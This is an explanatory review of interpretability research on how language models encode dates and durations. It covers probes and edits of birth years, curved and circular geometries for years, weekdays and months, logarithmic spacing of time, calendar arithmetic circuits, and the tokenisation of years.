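The edit gives this component only values that occur naturally, and the right result is known, because the model should now give the second person's decade. Without an edit, the average squared error was 13.7 (in decades squared). Swapping along the direction of a probe fitted without a penalty left the error at 13.7, although that probe had the best fit to its training names. A ridge probe reduced the error to 7.1, and DAS, which is trained on the results of swaps, reduced it to 6.4.

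The failure of the first probe has a mathematical explanation. Along each principal component of the activations, a ridge probe has the weight

covariance with the year / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of names. If λ is zero and the activations hardly vary along some component, a small accidental covariance produces a huge weight. The probe then points mostly along components that have no effect on the answer. A large λ prevents this. As λ grows, the ridge direction approaches the first PLS component, so Heinzerling and Inui's method avoids the problem too.

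Halving the error is weaker evidence of control than it seems. If the pairs are random, an edit that pushed every answer towards the middle of the century would also roughly halve the error, because the squared difference between two people's decades averages about twice the variance of the decades, while the squared distance from the average decade averages just the variance. Heinzerling and Inui's results are harder to explain this way, because their edits moved Popper's birth year both later and earlier from the same starting point. An error of 6.4 also still means a typical miss of about 25 years.

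If a model uses an encoded birth year, it should also use it to answer questions that don't ask for a year. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) tests this with questions of the form "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" The experiment adds the first PLS component to the activation at the end of the second name. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, this flipped the answer more often than adding a random direction did. But the score counts every changed answer, whether or not the change fits the new birth year. El-Shangiti and colleagues also did not explore how much the result depends on the size of the edit. The experiment is evidence that the models use the birth year in comparisons, but it doesn't show that they subtract or order two dates.

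To change the release dates that Llama 2 7B gives, Modell moved the model's activations along a fitted curve, using 1,400 songs, films and books, 200 from each decade. A completion counted as a success if it gave a year within two years of the target. The edits made success more likely, but how much depended on the layer and the target year. Edits towards the 1950s often stopped the model from giving a year at all.

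These experiments agree fairly well on the layers where editing a name can change the date a model gives. The birth-year swap worked best at layer 8 of 32. Modell's edits worked best at layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards, and El-Shangiti and colleagues' edits worked only in about the first half of each model. Probes read dates just as well from the later layers, but by then attention heads have presumably copied the date to the tokens where the model forms its answer, so editing the copy at the name no longer changes that answer. Neuron L19.3610 could still change the decade from layer 19 because Gurnee and Tegmark held its activation fixed on every token, including the last.

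## The shape of the line of years and where it comes from

If the activations for successive years lie along a curve, that could explain why straight-line edits made Karl Popper's stated birth year jump. Several studies have looked for such a curve directly.

### A line with bends in it

The shape is clearest for years written as numbers. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) examines the layer 7 activations of GPT-2 small for the years 1900 to 1999. Scaled to the same length and plotted on three principal components, they form a single winding curve. To check the order of the years along the curve, the paper links each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measures each year's distance from 1900 along those links. The resulting order has a Spearman correlation of over 0.99 with calendar order. Kendall's correlation, which compares the years two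 at a time, is 0.97, so about 98.5% of pairs are in the right order.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared several candidate shapes in newer models. Their prompts introduce three people, each born on the day of some event between 1900 and 2000 (such as Pius X becoming Pope), and end with "The oldest is". For each shape, they specified how far apart any two dates should be. They then fitted a three-dimensional projection of the activations to match those distances as closely as possible, and measured the remaining error on prompts not used in the fitting.

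On a straight line, dates 50 years apart are half as far from each other as dates 100 years apart. On a semicircle of radius 1, the distance is

2 sin(πδ/2)

where δ is the gap as a fraction of the century. The two ends are then 2 apart, but dates 50 years apart are already 1.41 apart. The semicircle fitted best in all five instruction-tuned models, which had between 2 and 70 billion weights. The squared error was about 7% to 14% of the total squared distance.

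The result is better evidence for a bend than for a semicircle, because the scores for different shapes were often close and the semicircle was one of the few bent lines tested. A good fit also didn't guarantee correct answers. Llama 3.1 70B had the best fit of the five models but named the right person only 18% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three names at random.

### Word counts that depend only on the gap

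*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains the bends with a theory of how often years appear near each other in text. It starts with simple Word2Vec-style word vectors, which are learned only from how often words appear near each other.

Let P_ij be the share of all nearby word pairs that consist of words i and j, and P_i the overall frequency of word i. If two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures the departure from that:

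M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

An entry is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts. It approaches 2 when they appear together far more often, and is −2 when they never do. For modest departures from chance, it is almost the same as the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j).

Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training such word vectors roughly amounts to finding vectors whose products reproduce M. These vectors come from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, and multiplying it by M scales every number by the same constant, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, which is the word's entry in the list times the square root of the eigenvalue's size. If the word vectors have only a few hundred coordinates, they use the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

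The theory's main assumption is that M depends only on the gap between two years. The years 1840 and 1850 would then be as strongly linked as 1940 and 1950, and no point on the timeline would be special. Karkada and colleagues checked this on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart and giving closer pairs more weight. It holds approximately, and the link weakens with the gap in a roughly exponential way (after a constant shift, which doesn't affect the shape):

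C(gap) = exp(−gap/σ)

where σ sets how slowly the link fades. The clearest exceptions are the two world wars. So many articles discuss those years that the curve has kinks there.

### An example with five years

In an example with the years 1951 to 1955, the entry in M for each pair of years is 0.5 to the power of the gap between them. Neighbouring years have an entry of 0.5, so they appear together 1.67 times as often as chance predicts. The entry for 1951 and 1955 is 0.0625, so they appear together about 6% more often than chance predicts. The row for 1951 is (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625) and the row for 1953 is (0.25, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.25).

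These numbers cannot come from a straight line. When the vectors reproduce M exactly, the squared distance between two years is

M_ii + M_jj − 2M_ij = 2 − 2 × 0.5^gap

This gives distances of 1, 1.22, 1.32 and 1.37 for gaps of one, two, three and four years. On a straight line, the last distance would be 4. The line has to bend because 1951 is almost as closely related to 1955 as it is to 1954.

Principal components measure positions relative to the average, so the next step is to centre M by subtracting the mean of each row and then of each column. The centred matrix has eigenvalues of 1.23, 0.73, 0.46, 0.36 and 0. The table gives the coordinates from the three largest, and the years that a linear probe without a penalty would predict from those coordinates.

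| Year | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Probe on component 1 | Probe on components 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | −0.62 | 0.43 | −0.29 | 1951.3 | 1951.0 |
| 1952 | −0.48 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 1951.7 | 1952.0 |
| 1953 | 0 | −0.56 | 0 | 1953.0 | 1953.0 |
| 1954 | 0.48 | −0.15 | −0.38 | 1954.3 | 1954.0 |
| 1955 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1954.7 | 1955.0 |

Component 1 puts the years in order, with wider gaps in the middle than at the ends. Component 2 is high at both ends and low in the middle, so plotting it against component 1 gives a U. The only assumption was that years appear together less often the further apart they are.

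For a long run of years spread evenly from x = −1 to x = 1, Karkada and colleagues proved that the components are alternating sine and cosine waves:

a₁ sin(k₁x), a₂ cos(k₂x), a₃ sin(k₃x), …

with a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), leaving out the constants that centre and scale each wave. The frequencies k_n increase from one component to the next, so the amplitudes a_n shrink. The slow waves at the start of the list produce the broad bend. The faster, weaker ones add small wiggles, which researchers call ripples. For a sequence that closes on itself, as the months do, the same reasoning gives a circle.

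The formula also shows that component 1 cannot order a long timeline by itself. Its wave always covers more than half a cycle, so it reverses direction before reaching either end. Five years are too few to show this, but with seven years and the same rate of decay, the first and last years lie closer to the middle of component 1 than their neighbours do. Other components are then needed to distinguish these years from their neighbours.

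### Why a straight readout still works

A linear probe can recover the year from a curved line of years if some weighted sum of the coordinates rises evenly with the year. In the example, component 2 doesn't help because it has the same value for 1951 and 1955. Component 1 alone gives an R² of 0.96 but crowds the years at each end together. Component 3 offsets this error, and adding it makes the predictions exact.

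This is a small case of a Fourier series, which adds waves together to make a shape such as a straight ramp. A timeline of five years needs only two useful waves, and longer timelines need more. For a long sequence that wraps around, Karkada and colleagues proved that a probe on the r largest components leaves at most about 1.2/(r − 1) of the variation unexplained. Eleven components are therefore enough for an R² of about 0.88.

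A test of the predicted rate used Wikipedia word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. Each of its 100 runs fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years and tested them on the rest. As components were added, the error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. With 60 components, as many as there were training years, the probe overfitted and its error on the other years rose sharply, but a ridge penalty prevented this.

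The theory fits several earlier results. It would explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes needed more principal components to predict calendar years than to order names. A sum of waves that approximates a ramp within one range need not do so outside it, which may be part of why Barenholtz's probes failed on dates before or after all their training examples. A model also needs very little of the curve to distinguish earlier from later. In OLMo 2 7B, van Adrichem and colleagues could shift the tense of a verb by swapping a one-dimensional year subspace.

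### What is left when the direct links are gone

The shape of the line of years may not come only from sentences that mention two years together. Karkada and colleagues tested this idea on the 12 months, not on years. They set every co-occurrence between two months to chance level and computed word vectors with 1,000 coordinates from the altered matrix. The months still came out in the right order around the year, with nearly the original distances.

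The order of the months survives the deletion because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears near December and January more than near August, which draws the winter months together even if no sentence names two of them. A matrix of only the months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore it. The eigenvalues associated with the seasonal pattern grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 12 × 12 entries.

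Years plausibly behave the same way, since the names of rulers, wars and inventions also belong to particular periods, but the deletion test on months does not establish this.

Word counts therefore already contain part of the geometry. A system that only tracked which words appear together would learn a bent, ordered line of years, so finding one inside a language model is weak evidence that the model has learned anything more about time.

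The proofs cover word vectors, not large language models, but Karkada and colleagues also plotted the activations of one such model, Gemma 2 2B, for prompts such as "In the year 1776". The curve for 1700 to 2020 looks much like the predicted one, though they give no numerical measure of the match. The plot also shows that years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations, because Gemma splits a year into single digits. The theory leaves out this effect.

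Even for word vectors, the theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute sizes. It assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the argument beyond calendars to other kinds of symmetry. From the symmetries of the chords in 371 Bach chorales, they predicted how vectors for the 24 major and minor chords would be arranged, and the real vectors matched closely (an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect).

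### Are distant years squeezed together?

A line can also be unevenly spaced. People tend to judge differences by proportion, so 10 and 20 seem further apart than 500 and 510. This is the Weber–Fechner law, in which perceived size grows with the logarithm of real size. *The Other Mind*, by Li, Yao and colleagues, reports a similar pattern for years, with the distances between them shrinking the further they are from the present.

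They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, a million ratings for each model. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with 1 to 72 billion weights. Subtracting each rating from 1 gives a distance, which they compared with three formulas:

- the log distance, |log i − log j|, which treats a year as an ordinary number
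- the digit distance, which counts the characters one must change to turn one year into the other
- the reference-log distance, which takes the logarithm of each year's distance from 2025 and subtracts one from the other if both years are on the same side of 2025, or adds them if not

The years 2015 and 2005 are 10 and 20 years before 2025, so their reference-log distance is log 20 − log 10, or 0.69. For 1815 and 1805 it is log 220 − log 210, or 0.05. The recent pair is about 15 times as far apart by this measure, although both gaps are ten years. The other two formulas give nearly the same result for both pairs, with a log distance of about 0.005 and a digit distance of 1.

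As a control, Li and colleagues repeated the task with "number" instead of "year". This table gives the R² of the formulas for the larger models.

| Model | Years: log | Years: digits | Years: reference-log | Numbers: log | Numbers: reference-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
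| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The wording matters. For numbers, the plain log distance fitted best in nine of the 12 models, and calling the same digits years weakened that fit in all nine. But the reference-log distance fitted the years best in only six of the 12, often by a small margin, although Li and colleagues write that it did so in most models. It also fitted GPT-4o's ratings better for numbers than for years, even though numbers have no present to measure from.

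The formula also separates the past from the future. For 2015 and 2035, it adds the logarithms to get a distance of 4.61, more than six times the distance between 2015 and 2005. Over the whole range, the average distance is about 1 for two years on the same side of 2025 and about 10.4 for two years on opposite sides. Whether a pair straddles 2025 therefore accounts for roughly 94% of the variation in the formula. A model whose ratings only distinguished past years from future years would fit it very well, so the R² values are better evidence of a boundary between past and future than of logarithmic spacing on either side.

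A test on neurons avoids this problem. Li and colleagues selected neurons that were consistently more active for digits after "Year:" than for the same digits after "Number:". Between 0.67% and 1.71% of the neurons qualified. For each year, Li and colleagues averaged the activity of the 1,000 strongest. In several models the average dipped at a particular year and rose on both sides, and the dip was sharpest in the largest models. They then fitted past and future years separately, so that the divide between past and future could not produce a good fit by itself. In layer 71 of Qwen2.5 72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variation for past years. This is the best evidence for compression in the paper, although it comes from the layer that fitted best.

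Li and colleagues also fitted linear probes to each layer while the models were rating pairs. In the Qwen models, the log distance was easiest to read in the early layers, and the reference-log distance overtook it later. In the larger Llama models, the two ended up about equal. They conclude that the models first process a year as a number and then place it relative to a reference point. However, the probes read the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to give its rating, so any formula that predicts the ratings should be easy to read there in the late layers.

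The models also rated pairs of future years as more similar than pairs of past years. Li and colleagues suggest this is because text contains few distinct events for years like 2310 and 2320, so little distinguishes them. They found the same clustering of future years in three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and take this as a sign that the pattern begins in the training text. But embedding models are also trained networks, so Karkada and colleagues' direct counts are better evidence of what the text contains.

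Those counts don't fit easily with compression. If only the gap between two years mattered, 1805 and 1815 would be as far apart as 2005 and 2015. The two results may still be compatible, because M corrects for how often each year appears, the plotted years end in 2020, and half of the rated years are future years that hardly anyone has written about. A fair comparison would need both measurements on the same years in the same model.

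### Is there a "subjective present"?

Li and colleagues write that larger models spontaneously establish a subjective reference point at around 2025. Their regressions cannot show this, because the researchers set the reference year to 2025 instead of fitting it. They reasoned that a model's idea of a year mixes temporal, numerical and other properties, so the best-fitting year might be impossible to interpret. That worry is reasonable, but 2010 or 1990 might have fitted just as well.

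They did make one estimate that doesn't assume a year. They slid a five-year window along the timeline and looked for the place where a model rated neighbouring years as least similar. If the Weber–Fechner law holds, that is where the reference point should be. Only five models gave a reasonably clear answer:

| Model | Estimated reference year |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2010 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2011 |
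| Qwen2.5 14B | 2012 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2020 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 |

All five estimates are recent years, but three are more than a decade before 2025. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other factors influence the estimates, and they keep 2025 for consistency between models.

The amount of text about each year could explain the windows, even if the model has no sense of the present. Recent years are written about most, so they have the most distinct associations, and neighbouring years are easier to tell apart. The windows show where a model distinguishes years most finely, but a separate test is needed to find which year it treats as now, for instance when it chooses a verb tense.

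### How far ahead a text looks

Logarithmic spacing may suit lengths of time better than calendar years, because a day matters much more to a plan for next week than to one for the next century. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied this planning horizon in seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. They used sets of ten sentences that differ only in the time phrase, such as "The family is eagerly waiting for their child to be born tomorrow". The phrases range from "tomorrow" (1 day) through "next week" to "in five hundred years" (182,500 days).

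To find a direction for the horizon, they trained a probe on other sentences to tell short horizons from long ones. They then measured how far along that direction the average activation for each of the ten phrases lay, and fitted

position = a × log(days) + b

in every layer. The average R² ranged from 0.905 in Pythia 12B to 0.954 in Qwen3 14B. The horizon is clearly encoded in order, and the spacing is at least roughly logarithmic.

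It is harder to say whether the scale is truly logarithmic, because each of the ten phrases usually names a span of time several times longer than the last. The logarithms of these spans follow the phrases' ranks, 1 to 10, with an R² of 0.99, so a model that encoded only the order of the phrases, in equal steps, would look almost the same. Gupta and Shenk compared the logarithm with the ranks using the Akaike information criterion, which weighs how well a formula fits against how many adjustable numbers it has. The logarithm scored better by 2.6 to 4.8 points, less than the 6 points they had set as decisive.

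Two more flexible curves, one with a change of slope and one that levels off at both ends, beat the logarithm by more than 6 points in every model. Gupta and Shenk treat them as refinements of the logarithmic law because they add a flattening at horizons of several centuries. Tiblias and colleagues had the spacing problem too. A logarithmic line best fitted durations from one day to four years in all their models, but they warn that the durations they used were already logarithmically spaced.

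The models also encode the time horizon when no explicit phrase states it. In a second set of sentences, only an activity, such as paying seasonal utility bills or developing an estate plan, reveals the horizon. Probes could also separate short from long horizons in these sentences with about 99% accuracy, but in every model they scored best at a later layer than with explicit phrases, as one would expect if the model has to infer the horizon from what it knows about the activity.

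In the middle third of the layers, the path through the ten horizons is 3.3 to 4.8 times as long as the straight line between its ends, but its positions along the probe's direction are still in good order. Calendar years also follow a winding path and are in order along a straight direction.

Gupta and Shenk also compared steering along the curve with steering in a straight line. In nine of 14 comparisons, the two methods differed negligibly in how natural they kept the model's predictions along the way. The largest exception was Gemma 2 2B with horizons implied by the activity, where the curve did much better. By contrast, when Wurgaft and colleagues edited ages and weekdays along a straight line, the model's answers jumped. But Gupta and Shenk did not check whether steering changed the plans a model writes, so they have shown only that straight steering does little damage.

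The parts of a model that encode the horizon most clearly are also not the ones that use it. Gupta and Shenk ranked the attention heads by how well a probe could read the horizon from their output, and again by how much the model's prediction changed when they swapped in a head's output from a sentence with the other horizon. The two top-ten lists had no heads in common in nine of 14 comparisons, and never shared more than three.

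## Weekdays, months and the counting of days

A timeline has two ends, but a week has none. If a model placed the weekdays along a line from Monday to Sunday, Sunday and Monday would be six steps apart, although one follows the other. Changing the order doesn't help, since any line leaves two days at its ends with a neighbour on only one side. On a circle, every day can be equally close to both its neighbours, but a circle takes two dimensions. If Monday is day 0, day k has the coordinates

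(cos(k × 360°/7), sin(k × 360°/7))

The months work the same way, with 12 in place of 7.

On a circle, a model could add days by turning. Take "two days from Saturday". Saturday is day 5, so it lies at 257.1°, which is the point (−0.22, −0.97). Two days correspond to a turn of 102.9°. A turn by the angle θ moves (x, y) to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

which here gives (1, 0), the position of Monday. Passing Sunday takes no extra step. With ordinary numbers, 5 + 2 makes 7, and the model would still have to subtract 7 to get back to Monday.

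### Finding the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes without specifying weekdays or months in advance. They started with the roughly 25,000 sparse autoencoder features for layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Each feature is a single direction, and an autoencoder should need several features with similar directions to cover a circle, so they grouped the features into 1,000 clusters by similarity of direction. They rebuilt the activations from each cluster's features alone and inspected plots of about half the clusters by eye. In one cluster the weekdays lay in order around a circle, and in another the months did.

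The same approach found both circles in Mistral 7B. There, the word "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

Points in a plane can also come from two unrelated features, such as latitude and longitude, or from features that never occur together. Engels and colleagues scored every cluster on how poorly these two explanations fitted it. The weekdays ranked 9th of 1,000 and the months 28th. Both are therefore good candidates for a feature that needs two dimensions, but the scores alone would not have distinguished them from other high-ranking clusters.

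### Using the circle in a calculation

Word statistics alone can produce a circle of months, so finding one doesn't show that a model uses it to calculate. Engels and colleagues tested whether models do, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They used 49 weekday prompts (seven days, with steps of one to seven) and 144 month prompts (12 months, with steps of one to 12).

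| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has circular representations of weekdays and months but can't do the task for either, since it scores about as well as random guessing, which would get about 7 weekday prompts and 12 month prompts right. Mistral failed all seven prompts that asked for the day seven days ahead, although the correct answer is the day named in the prompt.

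Engels and colleagues edited the circle in the two larger models. They fitted a probe that maps the activation at the starting day's token to that day's point on the circle, then moved the activation to another day's point and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In layer 8 of Mistral, it made the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention heads copy the day to the last token.

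The plane from the autoencoder's weekday cluster worked nearly as well as the probe in layer 8, where the probe was fitted, and better in nearby layers. In layer 6, the plane made the new answer about ten times as probable as the old one, while the probe left the two about equal. This is a good sign that the cluster reflects something in the model and not just a fit to 49 prompts.

These edits show that the circle tells later layers which day to start from. They don't show that those layers then turn it.

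### Addition first, calendar second

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model uses ordinary addition. For "six months after August", it first adds 6 and 8, and later layers convert 14 into February. Up to the neurons of layer 18, the researchers could use DAS to swap the starting month or the number of months at the last token with more than 95% success. After those neurons, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but swapping the result worked. Yet their probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

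The clearest evidence comes from swapping results between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all such swaps, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February".

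A group of 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in layer 18, does most of the adding. Removing them cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Their activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and neurons that share a period together represent the sum as an angle. The model therefore adds by rotating around circles, but with periods that suit decimal numbers rather than the seven-day week or the twelve-month year.

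Llama 3.1 8B made more errors when the count passed December, which should be no harder than passing June if the model worked by rotating a circle of months. With up to 24 months to add, it answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when it was higher. Questions that pass December also tend to involve larger numbers, but they accounted for most errors even when the model had to add at most 12 months. The model often got the addition right even when its final answer was wrong. When Feucht and colleagues copied results from month questions it had got wrong into the plain-sum prompt, the model gave the right total 63% of the time.

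These results are consistent with the edits by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting day at its own token, well before the addition. But they weaken the suggestion that models may find the answer by rotation, which Engels and colleagues based partly on a circle for the answer in a late layer of Mistral. In Llama, a similar circle appears only after the model has computed the sum. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward steps, so Mistral may still calculate differently.

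### Little between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues reported that "very early" on a day moves Mistral's activation slightly towards the day before, and "very late" towards the day after. The circle might therefore represent time continuously through the week, including times between the days.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt this interpretation. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. The time of day had its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the plane of the circle. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. A push of the same size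 along the direction for early and late changed it by one to two hours.

For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stays in line with one of the two days and moves towards the centre of the circle, so uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle at a steady speed in layer 2. The model's predictions changed in seven steps, staying nearly constant around each weekday and shifting quickly in between. Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smooth changes, but they edited layer 28, close to the output. Edits in layer 2 also produced steps on Wurgaft and colleagues' prompts. The curve between the weekdays may therefore exist only because researchers drew it through seven points. However, weekdays are separate words, so the result may not hold for quantities that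 vary continuously.

### A date the probe can read and the model can do without

Counting the days between two dates requires a calendar that is precise to the day. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, studied questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" Those dates are days 74 and 173 of a non-leap year, so the answer is 99. Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 42% of the test questions correctly.

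A ridge probe predicted each date's position on a yearly circle, given by the sine and cosine of its day of the year, with an R² of 0.98 in layer 1 and 0.996 in the best layer. Removing the probe's directions in layer 1 lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, but removing a four-dimensional subspace found in the same layer with a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) lowered it from 42% to zero. In three other models, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, removing a DAS subspace lowered accuracy by 44 to 51 points, while removing four random directions had almost no effect.

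The average angle between the probe's directions and the DAS subspace was 88°. (To measure it, one finds the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the next closest pair at right angles to those, and so on.) That sounds like a striking separation, but chance would give almost the same angle. Take a random direction of length 1 in a space with d dimensions. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average. The part of the direction that lies inside a subspace of k dimensions therefore has an average squared length of k/d, and the typical angle is about

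arccos √(k/d)

For a line and a plane in ordinary three-dimensional space, this gives 35°. Gemma's activations have 2,304 numbers, so the formula gives 88.3° for a two-dimensional subspace and 87.6° for a four-dimensional one. An angle of 88° therefore means the probe's directions are no closer to the DAS subspace than random ones would be.

The angle says little about what a removal will do, as a comparison of four removals shows:

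| Directions removed in layer 1 | Average angle to the DAS subspace | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Date probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| Four random directions | 87.6° | 0.04 |
| Four largest principal components | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| DAS subspace | 0° | 42.0 |

The principal components are also nearly at right angles to the DAS subspace, yet removing them reduced the model's accuracy by almost half. The argument that Gemma doesn't use what the probe decodes therefore has to rest on the removal experiments rather than the angles.

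### How much the removals prove

The probe's high score is weak evidence of what the model has learned. Fadnavis and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on an untrained Pythia 1.4B, whose weights were still random, and got an R² of 0.956. The prompt states the date, and random weights still give different tokens different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with "March" and which with "15".

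Removing the probe's directions also changed the activation very little. They held about 3% of its length, less than four random directions would hold, while the DAS subspace held 19%. The unpenalised birth-year probe in *Pretty Linear Liars* failed for a similar reason. The small size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because LEACE, a stronger method for erasing what linear probes can read, did no harm either. The description of the experiment suggests that the edits were made only at the last position before the answer. If so, the dates stayed intact at their own tokens, where attention heads in later layers could still read them.

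The DAS result has the opposite problem, because the search looked for the four directions whose removal would do the most damage. Removing them can ruin an answer without removing the information about dates. After the edit, the model no longer began its answers with a number, as it should still have done if it had lost only the two dates. The loss rose by about 69, whereas spreading the probability evenly over Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 12.5.

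It is also unclear what the subspace represents. It lies close to the input vectors for "January", "February" and "March", but the autoencoder features closest to it respond to forms of the verb "to be", which appears in the question.

Still, the damage was somewhat selective. Removing the same four directions left accuracy on simple sums and counting at 100% and lowered it by ten points on questions about taking items away. Searches on two separate halves of the prompts also found nearly the same subspace. So Gemma does depend on these directions for this task, but that dependence is partly specific to the wording. On differently worded questions, the removal lowered accuracy from 17.5% to 8.5%. The scoring also appears to use only the first token of the answer, which in Gemma is a single digit, and this narrows the task further.

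### Steps of one and two months

Fadnavis and colleagues also tried to reconstruct how Gemma counts the days. For each attention head, they computed how strongly it would attend from each day of the year to every other, and averaged the results by the number of days between the two. In 24 of the 208 heads, some gap stood out clearly. These gaps clustered around 30 and 61 days, with no cluster at seven.

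Thirty days is about a month, and eight of the 12 pairs of neighbouring months total 61 days (the paper counts seven). To add 99 days to 15 March, one can add 61 days to reach 15 May, 30 more to reach 14 June and the last eight to reach 22 June. The heads could supply steps like these, but the experiments don't show that Gemma counts this way.

The same two gaps also appeared in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one model. In Gemma, removing the ten most important of these heads lowered performance by 17.2 points. Nearly all the effect came from four of them, mainly in layers 11 and 12, while the other six, in layers 23 to 25, had little effect. (Elsewhere, the paper reports that no head after layer 15 has such a gap.) Across the model, how clearly a head showed a gap was almost unrelated to its effect on the answer, with a rank correlation of 0.035. Pythia also had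 133 heads with a preferred gap before training and only 62 after. A preferred gap is therefore weak evidence that a head helps to count days.

The last stage of the proposed mechanism is in the neurons of the later layers. In layers 18 and 19, their output lies more along the probe's directions, and from layer 20 more of it lies in the DAS subspace. Fadnavis and colleagues interpret this as a change from "when" to "how long". One feature in layer 22 would fit this interpretation, because it could help adjust 30-day steps to the actual length of a month. Its average activation is 0.86 for months with 31 days, 0.18 for months with 30 and zero for February.

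Removing the neurons' output in any layer from 18 to 24 made the right answer less probable, so these layers contribute. The evidence for a change from position to duration is much weaker. Fadnavis and colleagues measured it on prompts for the 365 days of the year rather than on questions with two dates, so the model had no duration to compute. Removing single features that respond to the length of the month also had almost no effect.

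### What carries over to people and events

The check on an untrained network would be useful for any date probe, but it should be harder to pass with written dates than with names, because text such as "March 15th" already contains the date. The name "Karl Popper" doesn't include his birth year, 1902, so a probe on names in a network with random weights could learn only which words tend to go with which period.

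Heinzerling and Inui could change the birth years a model gave by editing activations along directions from which those years can be read, so the finding that models don't use such directions does not extend to birth years. Their method favours directions along which activations vary a lot, and they edited the tokens of the person's name. Either difference could explain why their edits worked while removing the calendar probe's directions had no effect.

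The circles of weekdays and months, and the steps of 30 and 61 days, belong to a repeating calendar, so they don't explain how a model dates a person to a particular century. The adding neurons in Llama are more likely to matter for that, because the model uses them for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, and "ten years after 1902" is also a sum. But Feucht and colleagues tested no sums above 200, which excludes years like 1902.

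## How the written form of a date affects what models do with it

Most models receive the year 1902 as more than one token. A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary by byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text. The results for numbers are haphazard. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example of a vocabulary with a token for 710 but none for 711.

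Many developers have since set a fixed rule for splitting numbers into tokens. Llama 2 and Qwen models split them into single digits, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 split them into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left. The three-digit rule turns 1902 into "190" and "2", so the first token gives the decade and the second gives the year within it.

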